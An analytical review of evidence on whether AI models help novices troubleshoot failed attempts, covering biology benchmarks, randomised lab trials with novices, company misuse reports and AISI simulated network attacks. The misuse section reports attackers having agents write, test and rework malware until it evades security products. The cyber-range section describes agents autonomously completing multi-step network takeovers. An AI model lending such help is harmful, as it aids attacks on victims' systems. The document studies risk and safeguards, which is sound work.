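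Ho and Berg also object that written questions can't test physical skill, or whether somebody could get a suitable laboratory. But they think people sometimes overstate the importance of physical skill, and that success on questions about other kinds of tacit knowledge should still change a sceptic's mind somewhat. They conclude that the tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs, but that they make the danger hard to rule out.

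Test developers claim less for their results than headlines suggest. Beam's developers describe VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of whether anybody could complete a harmful project. OpenAI says that laboratory studies may eventually overturn the conclusions it draws from its four tests. AISI, however, says its internal studies show that the skill carries over into practice. It reports that novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success could also arise because more determined people both ask more questions and try harder.

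The design of the tests also addresses some of Ho and Berg's specific complaints. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench avoids the problem of readily available correct versions by using protocols that nobody can look up. SecureBio recommends the all-or-nothing format for VCT, which Ho and Berg note is harder for models than either single-choice or open-ended questions, so VCT's scores are not inflated by an easy format. Neither feature accounts for the lab skill of the person doing the experiment.

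The word "saturated" causes confusion. Testers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models, usually because they get nearly everything right. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 called VCT saturated because the model had outscored the human experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was under 44%. OpenAI now says that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, although Astra gets fewer than half the questions right. That would make sense if many of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have faulty answers, but OpenAI does not give a reason. If the highest achievable score is well below 100%, Astra is closer to perfect than its score suggests. Otherwise, there is still plenty of troubleshooting it cannot do.

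### Where models still fall short

ProtocolQA's open-ended version is the clearest case of a troubleshooting test that models have not mastered. This is odd, because the test covers well-known published methods, which models should know best, and Ho and Berg considered the multiple-choice sets from LAB-Bench largely saturated by June 2025. Removing the answer options evidently made the questions much harder, which suggests that some of the skill models show on other multiple-choice tests is skill at recognising a good answer. That skill is more useful to someone who already has a shortlist of causes than to someone who has no idea what went wrong.

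Even so, half of the 19 experienced scientists did no better than Astra. A novice would welcome help from any of them, so Astra's score is a failure only if the standard is to beat them all.

Models do worse when the answer depends on an experiment that nobody has written about. OpenAI has four such tests, intended to detect help for experts rather than novices, and Astra fell short of the company's threshold on all of them. One test uses measurements of how 411 small changes to a well-studied human protein affected its function. The model sees about half of the results and must predict the rest. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect, Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.30. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after consulting 14 outside experts, and admits that choosing the number was difficult.

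Troubleshooting sometimes requires understanding a system well enough to predict whether a new remedy will work. The benchmark questions rarely require this, because an expert had to know the answer to write the question. They are therefore a better guide to how a model would handle known faults in an established method than to how it would handle a problem nobody has solved.

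## Trials in which novices worked with a model

The last premise of the argument is that attackers can get help from a model with a failed attempt and act on it. Benchmarks cannot test this, but trials with human participants can, at least in part. In trials so far, novices with models have done far better than those without at answering hard questions on a computer, but only slightly better, if at all, at laboratory work.

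### Active Site's laboratory trial

The largest laboratory trial is Active Site's, which Hong and colleagues ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half were from biological fields. The 127 who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population, so they probably learned faster than most people would.

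All 153 participants had four hours of general training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that developers use to catch dangerous biology questions. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but not post on them, and they could not message or email anyone for advice. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

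The five tasks used only harmless materials. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people finished all three. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%).

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded without | Median attempts to succeed, with models | Median attempts to succeed, without |
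|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids with a pipette | 81.8% | 77.6% | 5 | 8 |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 3 | 4 |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 2 | 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring the RNA in a sample | 10.4% | 6.6% | 2 | 2 |

Hong and colleagues report most of these results as differences and ratios, and the percentages follow from those.

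The clearest gain was in growing cells, with a P value of 0.059. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time. The researchers tested four tasks this way without correcting for the number of tests. If models helped with none of the four, and the tasks were independent, there would still be about a 22% chance of at least one P value this low.

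The gain in speed looks firmer. Half of the people with models had succeeded at growing cells by day 31, and half of the others by day 45. Averaged over everyone, including those who never succeeded, people with models were about six days faster, with a 95% interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of one to 11 days.

People with models also got further on tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at every step except the last one in the DNA task, the share of people who completed it was larger in the model group. (Active Site's summary counts 16 steps out of 17.) This is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because more people with models started the tasks, and a group with more starters will tend to stay ahead at every later step. Starting a task also mostly involves planning and choosing materials,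 not troubleshooting.

### How much uplift the trial could have missed

Fewer people finished than almost anyone had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the main measure could easily miss a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

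The 95% interval for the difference runs from ten percentage points worse with models to seven points better, which excludes the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected. But the data are compatible with models multiplying the chance of finishing by anything from 0.24 to 2.6, so they do not exclude a doubling.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that the chance of success at a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI models, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate for the core sequence was 1.3, although the raw ratio, which depends on only nine people, is 0.79. Participants had to succeed with cells before they could try the virus, so finishing the sequence meant succeeding at both the DNA and the virus. Multiplying the ratios for those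 two tasks, 0.85 and 1.54, also gives about 1.3, which suggests why the estimate is higher than the raw ratio.

The researchers chose this analysis after the planned one produced too few successes to be informative, so some caution is warranted. The doubling or tripling that Amodei cites came from different tests. For ordinary laboratory tasks, however, a doubling is compatible with Active Site's estimate, but a tripling is just outside it.

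Differences between people mattered a good deal. If success at the DNA and virus tasks had been independent, about two people in each group would have managed both. Four did in one group and five in the other, so the same few people tended to succeed at both tasks. Of the traits and habits the researchers checked, only the reasoning score clearly predicted success at growing cells. Scoring 15 points higher went with about 1.9 times the odds of success, about the same as the difference between the two groups on that task.

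Righetti helped run the trial. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, he writes that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also values the result as a baseline, because people had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided.

### Attempts, photographs and videos

The trial is the best available test of the argument about failed attempts because it allowed unlimited attempts, although time was short. People who succeeded at the three hardest tasks typically did so on their second attempt, and the trial ended before most of the others had made one.

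In the teapot example, better planning helps more than better diagnosis when the beginner has only one or two attempts at each step, but better diagnosis helps more with three. Active Site's figures fit that pattern. People with models needed fewer attempts at the two tasks that participants repeated most, using a pipette and growing cells, and no fewer at the other three. But better first instructions could also explain this, and the medians leave out everyone who never succeeded, however many times they tried.

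The pipetting results are interesting because pipetting depends on hand skill, which is supposed to be hard to teach in words. Each attempt was 15 samples, so the typical successful participant measured out about 120 samples without a model and 75 with one. Both figures roughly fit Olvera's remark that students sometimes need 50 or more tries. Half of the model group had passed by day two, and half of the others by day three. The novices did need practice, but for days rather than months, and those with models may have needed a little less.

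Hong and colleagues report that, according to the chat records, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. The models lacked knowledge and reasoning that a conversation ought to be able to convey. AISI reports a similar weakness in models of the same period, which could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to put them together in the right order.

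Participants do not seem to have used images much. About 40% of those with models never uploaded one, although that count excludes Claude, which produced about a quarter of the text, so some of them may have sent images there. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the METR post, Righetti suspects that more data is needed to tell whether images help with troubleshooting. The evidence is consistent both with images being useless for these tasks and with most people sending the wrong ones.

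Both groups preferred YouTube to any single model, even though participants with models used them more than any one website. This suggests that participants felt a greater need for demonstrations than for diagnosis. However, the preference was only reported in a survey, and participants with access to several models may have divided their praise between them. Over the weeks, people who had models came to think they were less helpful, while people who did not have them became more convinced that they would have helped.

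### Novices answering questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices some of the kinds of questions used to test models. Ten people without a science background took written tests over two months, alternating between questions on which they could use models and questions on which they could use only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computer task each, either with models or without. Those with models could choose between several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

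Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval it gives, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The chance of a right answer rose by a factor closer to three and a half.

On VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question scored 22.2%. The novices with models also scored higher than the experts on SecureBio's test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower on its test of general molecular biology methods (25.3% to 32.5%). All of the novices' scores come from the ten people without a science background, so a few unusually good or bad participants could have shifted them considerably.

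Only one of the eight tests, a long virology design exercise, showed no gain. Novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper that the exercise was based on, and they think this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. The models had to find the paper themselves. A mistake that left a required part of the question out of the instructions also affected this test, as did some refusals by the models.

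An AI model that did not know which group each written answer came from judged that novices with models corrected major errors in a larger share of their answers than novices without them. The difference was about 37 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 67). But when asked what had been most useful, only 12% of the participants chose finding errors, while 35% chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information. People may not notice how much a helper's corrections matter. These were also errors in written reasoning, which are easier to see than a spoiled sample.

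*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls Active Site's trial and this one the most rigorous attempts so far to assess the risk empirically. The two are hard to compare directly, however, because one measured whether people could write a correct answer and the other whether they could produce a correct sample.

### Two smaller sets of laboratory results

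The pilot study at Los Alamos had only ten participants, but it recorded each person's first and second attempts separately. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked the participants to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, which took about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

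According to the researchers' table, one of the two people with ChatGPT who failed the first attempt succeeded on the second, as did two of the four without it. Half recovered in each group, so the model's apparent advantage came entirely from the first attempt. A laboratory test later confirmed the protein in the samples of three people with the model and two without. The study offers no sign that models help most after a failure, but the numbers are far too small to show that they don't help then, and the staff's guidance between attempts would have hidden such help.

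AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes larger gains. In one study of planning, people without a scientific background wrote a laboratory protocol with a model, and their odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times those of a group using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). In AISI's laboratory studies, heavier users of the model succeeded more often, but AISI does not say how many people took part, how often they succeeded, or how people without a model fared on the same tasks. It says it hopes to release more of this work.

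### Does asking more help?

Active Site's finding that people who used models more did not do significantly better conflicts with AISI's finding less than it seems to. Hong and colleagues tested the link only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. They estimate that heavier use went with 1.39 times the odds of success, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.73. The best guess is a positive link, as in AISI's studies, but the data are compatible with a strong link, a weak one or none.

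The two groups also measured use of the model differently. AISI looked at how much people interacted with the model during the experiment, while Active Site measured the average amount of text per session across everything a person was working on. By Active Site's measure, someone who spent most of the summer asking about the DNA task would count as a heavy user, although none of that text was about growing cells. The amount of text is also a poor measure of how many useful questions someone asked, since one request for a full set of instructions can produce more text than a dozen short exchanges about a problem.

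A deeper difficulty is that people choose how much to ask. Determination may explain AISI's result, but people who are stuck may also ask more, which would make models look useless or even harmful. Suppose that heavy use of a model raises everyone's chance of baking a good loaf by ten percentage points. Half of a class of 100 are natural bakers, who succeed 80% of the time with little use and 90% with heavy use. The other half struggle, and succeed 30% of the time with little use and 40% with heavy use.

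| Who asks the model most | Heavy users who succeed | Light users who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 struggling bakers and 10 natural ones | 50% | 70% |
| 10 struggling bakers and 40 natural ones | 80% | 40% |

In the first row, heavy users do 20 points worse than light users, and in the second they do 40 points better, although the model helps everyone equally. Active Site's participants had eight weeks and several hard tasks, so they had plenty of time to get stuck. The second pattern might be more likely if AISI's tasks were shorter or its participants could succeed by persisting, but AISI has not published enough detail to check.

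Neither result can therefore show whether asking a model more questions helps. To test that, researchers would have to control how much help people get, for example by randomly allowing some people five questions a day and others 50. Until then, the comparison between Active Site's two randomly assigned groups is better evidence about the value of models than either finding about heavy use.

### Why question scores and laboratory results differ

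There are several proposed explanations for why models do so well on questions but help so little in the lab, and all of them could be partly true.

One explanation is that novices ask models poor questions. On VCT, the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored well below o3 alone, so they would probably have done better by copying its answers. Instead, 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. A person with a failed experiment must also write the question, so poor questions probably hinder novices even more in a laboratory.

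Hong and colleagues suggest that more than the four hours of training they provided might have helped. Participants' use of models ranged from almost nothing to about 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). But people with more experience of AI models before the trial did not clearly gain more from them, which gives some reason to doubt that practice with chatbots is what participants lacked.

Another explanation is that novices cannot judge a model's answers, a point Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes and Hong and colleagues also suggest. When novices told Zhang and colleagues that they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time with a model and about 35% without one. A wrong answer may lose one mark on a test, but it can waste several days in a laboratory. The DNA task is the best example, because asking for materials sooner did not help people whose model had recommended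 the wrong ones. An expert might have caught the models' mistakes, but better models would have made fewer of them, so the users were not solely to blame.

A third possibility is that novices lack the hand skill to carry out good advice. Sceptics such as Olvera would expect this, and the popularity of YouTube supports it. But Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, and it was the easiest of the core tasks. More than half of the people with only the internet managed it, and models seemed to help most with it. The task on which models failed to help depended heavily on choosing the right pieces and materials. For these methods, then, a lack of hand skill seems a weaker explanation than unnoticed mistakes in the advice. It might be a much stronger one for work that takes months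 of practice.

The results also depend a good deal on what the comparison group could use instead of a model. VCT's questions are search-proof, so it is unsurprising that novices with only the internet got about one in 20 right. Active Site's tasks used standard methods, for which the internet offers many instructions and videos, so a model had less to add. The one test on which Zhang and colleagues found no gain fits this explanation, because the novices without models had the key paper. If the explanation is right, a laboratory trial built around poorly documented problems might show more uplift than Active Site's did, even with the same models and people.

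If the explanation is that novices ask poorly, better interfaces could raise uplift without any improvement in the models. If it is that novices cannot spot mistakes, uplift would rise if the models made fewer mistakes or if trained people used them. Nobody seems to have published a trial of experienced people working at the bench with and without models. Righetti argues in the METR post that researchers should start piloting studies of experts now, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new.

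### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026. Participants in Active Site's trial began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in August, with about two weeks left. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The result applies to the models of summer 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

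Newer models might well have done better on the DNA task. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that make fewer errors in analysing sequences, and fewer wrong recommendations would have helped at a step that most people failed. On VCT, which is closer to troubleshooting, the best models have improved only moderately since o3. A better model also does not by itself make a novice better at describing a problem.

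Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether benchmark results still mean what people think they mean. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which he says is comparable to what it costs to build a leading biology benchmark. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people to run such trials, since the Active Site trial took four people more than a year.

### A trial that would isolate diagnosis

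To separate help after a failure from help before the first attempt, a trial could have everyone make the first attempt without a model. The researchers would then randomly assign those who failed either to get a model or to continue with the internet alone. Any difference between the two groups on the second attempt would come from help with the failure. Comparing people given a model only after failing with everyone who had one from the start would be misleading, because people who fail are not a random sample.

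Romero-Severson and colleagues propose that future trials include obstacles that are hard to diagnose, such as incomplete materials or mislabelled samples. If the researchers plant the fault, nearly every first attempt fails for a known reason. In the starch test, for instance, they could give every pupil a bottle of iodine that had gone off, then ask each pupil to write down the likely cause of the failure before trying again. A pupil who names the iodine has diagnosed the fault, and if the next attempt also fails, that pupil needs a different kind of help.

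A third group could receive a short note from an expert giving the correct cause of the failure, which would show how much a perfect diagnosis helps a novice. Suppose that 20% of people succeed on the second attempt with only the internet, 35% with a model and 50% with the expert's note. Diagnosis could then add at most 30 percentage points, and the model added 15 of them. The 50% who fail even with the note need practice or something else that a diagnosis doesn't provide. If the note made little difference, the sceptics would be right that failed attempts are mostly a matter of skill.

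Distinguishing 20% from 35% reliably would take about 135 people in each group, or roughly 400 in all, which is more than twice as many as Active Site had. But each person might need only a few sessions instead of 39. The researchers would also have to choose faults that resemble people's actual mistakes, since a mislabelled bottle may be easier or harder to diagnose than a novice's own mistake.

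It would be cheaper to start with the records that Active Site already has. Its logs include participants' conversations with models, and its results show when each attempt failed, so researchers could compare what people asked just after a failure with whether their next attempt succeeded. This would still compare people who chose to ask with people who did not. It would also be slow, because somebody has to read the advice and judge whether it was correct. Righetti lists finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation as one of the problems that future trials will have to solve.

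## When the failed attempt is software

Much of what slowed novices in the laboratory trials has no counterpart in programming. Running a program again takes no manual skill, and the next attempt can start within seconds. Help with failed attempts should therefore work best in software. AI companies have also published many cases of attackers asking for this kind of help.

### How programs fail

Suppose a school weather club writes a short program that averages each day's temperature readings. One morning the program stops with a divide-by-zero error on line 12. The thermometer's battery had died, so the day's file was empty and the program divided by a count of zero. A pupil who pastes the program and the error message into a chatbot has supplied nearly everything needed to diagnose the problem. The pupil with the pale leaf could easily forget to mention the dark cupboard, but here the error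 message points to the missing readings.

If the pupil lets the model run commands on the computer, the model can also fix the program. It adds a line that skips empty days, runs the program, reads the next error message and continues until the averages appear. Developers call a model that works through a series of actions like this an agent. The agent diagnoses the fault and does the work in one loop, so the distinction between the two, which is clear at a laboratory bench, mostly disappears.

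The table compares typical cases in three fields, and each entry has exceptions.

| | Software | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | From almost nothing to tens of dollars of computing | Ingredients and hours of work | Materials, fresh living samples and often days of work |
| Time until a failure shows | Often seconds | Minutes to days | Often days or weeks |
| What the failure reveals about its cause | Often the line where the program stopped | Sometimes a telling colour or texture, sometimes only a poor yield | Often little, because many causes look alike |
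| Who can run the next attempt | The model itself | Usually a person | Usually a person, with practised hands for some steps |

Chemistry falls between the other two on most of these features, but its failures aren't necessarily easy to diagnose. AISI's specialists scored slightly lower on troubleshooting questions in chemistry than in biology.

Programs can also fail silently. If the thermometer records a missing reading as −999, the weather program runs normally but gives a wrong average. With 23 readings of 10°C and one missing, the average comes out as −32°C. Any pupil would notice that, but a smaller error could go undetected for months. The pupil can check for such errors with a control, such as running the program on three readings whose average is already known. A model can run that control in a moment, but somebody still has to know what a correct result looks like.

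Being able to make many attempts also changes how much good diagnosis helps. In the teapot example, a beginner with a 10% chance of diagnosing the fault after each failure had a 1.5% chance of finishing when each step allowed three attempts. With 50 attempts at each step, that chance rises to 98%. Raising the chance of diagnosis to 30% can add almost nothing to that, but it cuts the average number of attempts needed to finish from 40 to about 17. A better troubleshooter therefore mainly saves time for somebody who can occasionally find a fault alone. A model could make the difference between failing and finishing for somebody who can never find one, because their chance of finishing alone is 0.24% however many attempts they make.

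### Attackers' use of models for debugging

Programmers call this kind of troubleshooting debugging, and misuse reports from four large AI companies mention it. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) lists it among attackers' uses of AI, along with research and writing fraudulent emails. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who asked ChatGPT to fix code errors in several programming languages, including a web request that would not work. In another OpenAI case, *Cyber Operation* (2025), people linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups used their accounts mainly to make and troubleshoot prototypes.

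State-backed groups do the same. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese group that used Google's Gemini model several days a week, partly to troubleshoot code, and an Iranian group that used it for debugging. The May edition (2026) concludes that attackers, like ordinary users, most often use models to "conduct research and troubleshoot tasks".

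The May edition also describes a shift from models that advise to models that take part in attacks. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, one group, which included two undergraduates, had agents write attack code, test it on the group's own copies of the target product and edit it until it worked. Another group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had agents rework its malware whenever security products detected it. In both cases a person set the goal and the agents dealt with most of the failures, so there was little conversation about what had gone wrong.

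*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the largest count, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the account holders used Claude to develop tools, a category that includes writing and debugging code, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Some 80% had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so most had access to a model that could test its own work. The percentages may not hold for attackers in general, because the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to classify.

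The gap between the two percentages fits the argument about attempts that are easy to repeat. Attackers can run a tool on their own computers a hundred times without anyone noticing, but a mistake inside a victim's network may alert the defenders and end the attack. The gap could also have a simpler cause, such as many account holders never getting into a network.

### Whether debugging held the attackers back

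Debugging help looks like a convenience for attackers who were already skilled. OpenAI judged that the ScopeCreep developer, who understood the inner workings of Windows, wanted to work faster. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a hacker and a scam network tried to use models to do their existing work more efficiently and without errors. In February 2026, Google reported productivity gains but no breakthrough in what state-backed groups could do. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Warns AI is Supercharging Cyberattacks*, Microsoft similarly says that attackers use AI to speed up tasks that would otherwise take hours or days, but that human operators are still needed.

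OpenAI went further in the case of the criminal groups and found no evidence that its models gave them capabilities they could not have got from public sources. Comparison with public sources is a demanding test for facts and instructions but a poor one for troubleshooting. A public forum may explain a type of error without telling someone which of their 2,000 lines of code contains it. A model that finds the line saves an evening's work if the person would have found it anyway, but if they would have given up, it gives them a working program they would not otherwise have had, even though every fact it used was public.

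A few cases point towards the second possibility. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to make ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and then sold it. Anthropic's 2026 account adds that some operators did not understand the networks they attacked and left the details to the model. It argues that shortages of working attack code and of people skilled enough to use it used to limit attackers, and that agents now ease both. If so, these people needed somebody to do the programming, and a model that could only explain error messages might have helped them very little.

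Guru and colleagues provide some evidence that help from models does not depend much on an attacker's skill. They scored account holders on the threat they posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. The account holders' technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest. But the score measures how worrying a case looks, and the researchers say it does not predict whether an attack would succeed. It also does not measure how the same people would have done without Claude.

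No company has a comparison with attackers who didn't use its model, because it sees only those who did. OpenAI also says it could not verify what the criminals did outside ChatGPT. Anthropic's account uses "uplift" in a different sense, which covers the speed, scale and depth of the harm. By that measure, a skilled attacker who works three times as fast has gained a lot, even if their chance of success has hardly changed.

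I think debugging help was mostly a convenience for experienced attackers, and that for beginners the model's ability to write and run the code mattered more than its explanations. The point about beginners depends on a few cases that Anthropic picked because they were notable. Even a convenience can do harm, since an attacker who finishes sooner can go on to another victim.

### Simulated network attacks

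AISI has tested what models can do without human help. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses, and has an agent attack them. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the system condenses the record of earlier work so that the agent can keep going.

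At the end of 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled with such long attacks. It tested the first three stages of a nine-stage range separately, and models increasingly passed the easiest but seldom the other two. No model had yet finished The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

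The results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. With ten attempts each, the difference between three finishes and six could be luck, but the jump from none is hard to dismiss. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

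An agent could hardly finish 32 steps without recovering from failures. If the steps were independent, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% at each step. AISI does not publish how often the models failed and recovered, but if we guess that an agent gets each step right first time in 80% of cases, it would finish only about once in 1,260 attempts without recovery. To finish 30% of the time, it would have to recover from about four in five failures. The ranges are probably a better test of troubleshooting than any set of written questions, because the agent has to notice the failure itself and nobody has chosen the relevant clues for it.

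A full attempt is also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that using all 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. It costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download, though neither got as far as Opus 4.6 on average. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls happen because a model lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain long work. Only the first would be a failure of troubleshooting in the ordinary sense.

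The ranges are easier than real targets because the agent starts with access to the network, the network is small and vulnerable, and nobody is defending it. Actions that would set off an alarm in a real company have no consequences, so the agent can fail as often as its budget allows. AISI therefore says that it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI plans to build a range with active defenders, where some failures would set the agent back, making the test more like work in a laboratory.

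### Which premises hold better in software

Three of the argument's five premises hold more firmly for software than for laboratory work. A remote helper can find the fault and explain the fix, because the program and the error message are already text. Models do this well, and the evidence includes whole tasks on the ranges as well as written answers. A novice can also act on the help, since an agent applies the fix itself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that novices cannot judge a diagnosis is much weaker when a test can check the diagnosis in seconds.

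The premise that good help is scarce holds less well for software. Most bugs in malicious programs are ordinary bugs, explained on public websites, and a person can ask about a failed web request without revealing much about its purpose. The premise that projects fail mostly because attempts go wrong seems true of writing a tool but less true of using one, since a working tool can still fail against a victim who has updated their software or is watching the network.

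The stronger premises do not carry over to biology, because they depend on the features in the table. A model whose diagnosis is right 30% of the time finishes the five-step teapot in almost every case if each step allows 50 attempts, but in only 12% of cases if each step allows three. The same skill at diagnosis therefore looks much better in software than in biology. An agent's success in a simulated network shows that it can find a fault when a wrong guess sets it back very little. A novice with a failed cell culture needs a model that is right within the first guess or two, and has to carry out the remedy by hand.

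Even biology work done on a computer has only some of software's advantages. AISI expects agents to cut the time needed to design some DNA constructs from weeks to days. A computer can immediately check whether the design file is in the correct format, but testing whether the design works in a living cell requires laboratory work that may take weeks.

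## What the evidence means for risk thresholds and safeguards

A company releasing a model usually has to decide how much protection the model needs based on high scores on troubleshooting questions and little laboratory evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have each defined two levels of ability in biology and chemistry that call for stronger safeguards. Both companies place their best models between the two levels, but they give troubleshooting tests different weight.

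### The companies' thresholds

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High: gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | CB-1: gives somebody with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon |
| Higher level | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | CB-2: does the work of the rare experts on whom new weapons depend |
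| Main evidence | Question sets with fixed pass marks | A judgement over several kinds of test, including exercises with experts |

OpenAI's High label depends on four tests of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives each test an "indicative threshold" taken from human experts' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol passed three of the four, so OpenAI kept treating it as High. It failed the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, as did every other model in the comparison. For the Critical level, OpenAI uses a different kind of test, such as predicting which proteins will bind to each other, and applies a majority rule. It skipped the last of the three Critical tests because the model had already failed the other two.

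These tests check whether a model has the knowledge that would ease what OpenAI suspects is a bottleneck for novices, but they don't measure uplift. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that organisation is the larger obstacle, a model could pass all four tests and still give attackers little help. OpenAI also uses the biology results to rate models in chemistry, because biological threats could be more severe. Aum's history suggests that biology results are an imperfect guide to chemistry, since its chemists succeeded while its biologists got stuck.

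The label has hardly changed across models. OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.4 in March, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the newer model's results on the High-level biology tests had declined slightly.

Anthropic reached its lower level with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It added protections against help with weapons because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would give such help to people with basic STEM backgrounds, and it called the decision precautionary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts that model at CB-1 and short of CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". Three months earlier, it had called the same judgement about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models.

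High scores on troubleshooting questions are weak evidence about CB-2, which concerns invention. Anthropic relies more on results from people who work with the model. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, more than 12 experts questioned that model and gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift. In a separate trial, people used it to write virology protocols, which contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The trial counted errors in written protocols, so it didn't test whether the model could help somebody recover from a failed experiment.

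For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic asked teams of specialists to complete demanding research exercises in 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic does not say what result would have reached that threshold. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR also notes how much that decision depends on exercises with people.

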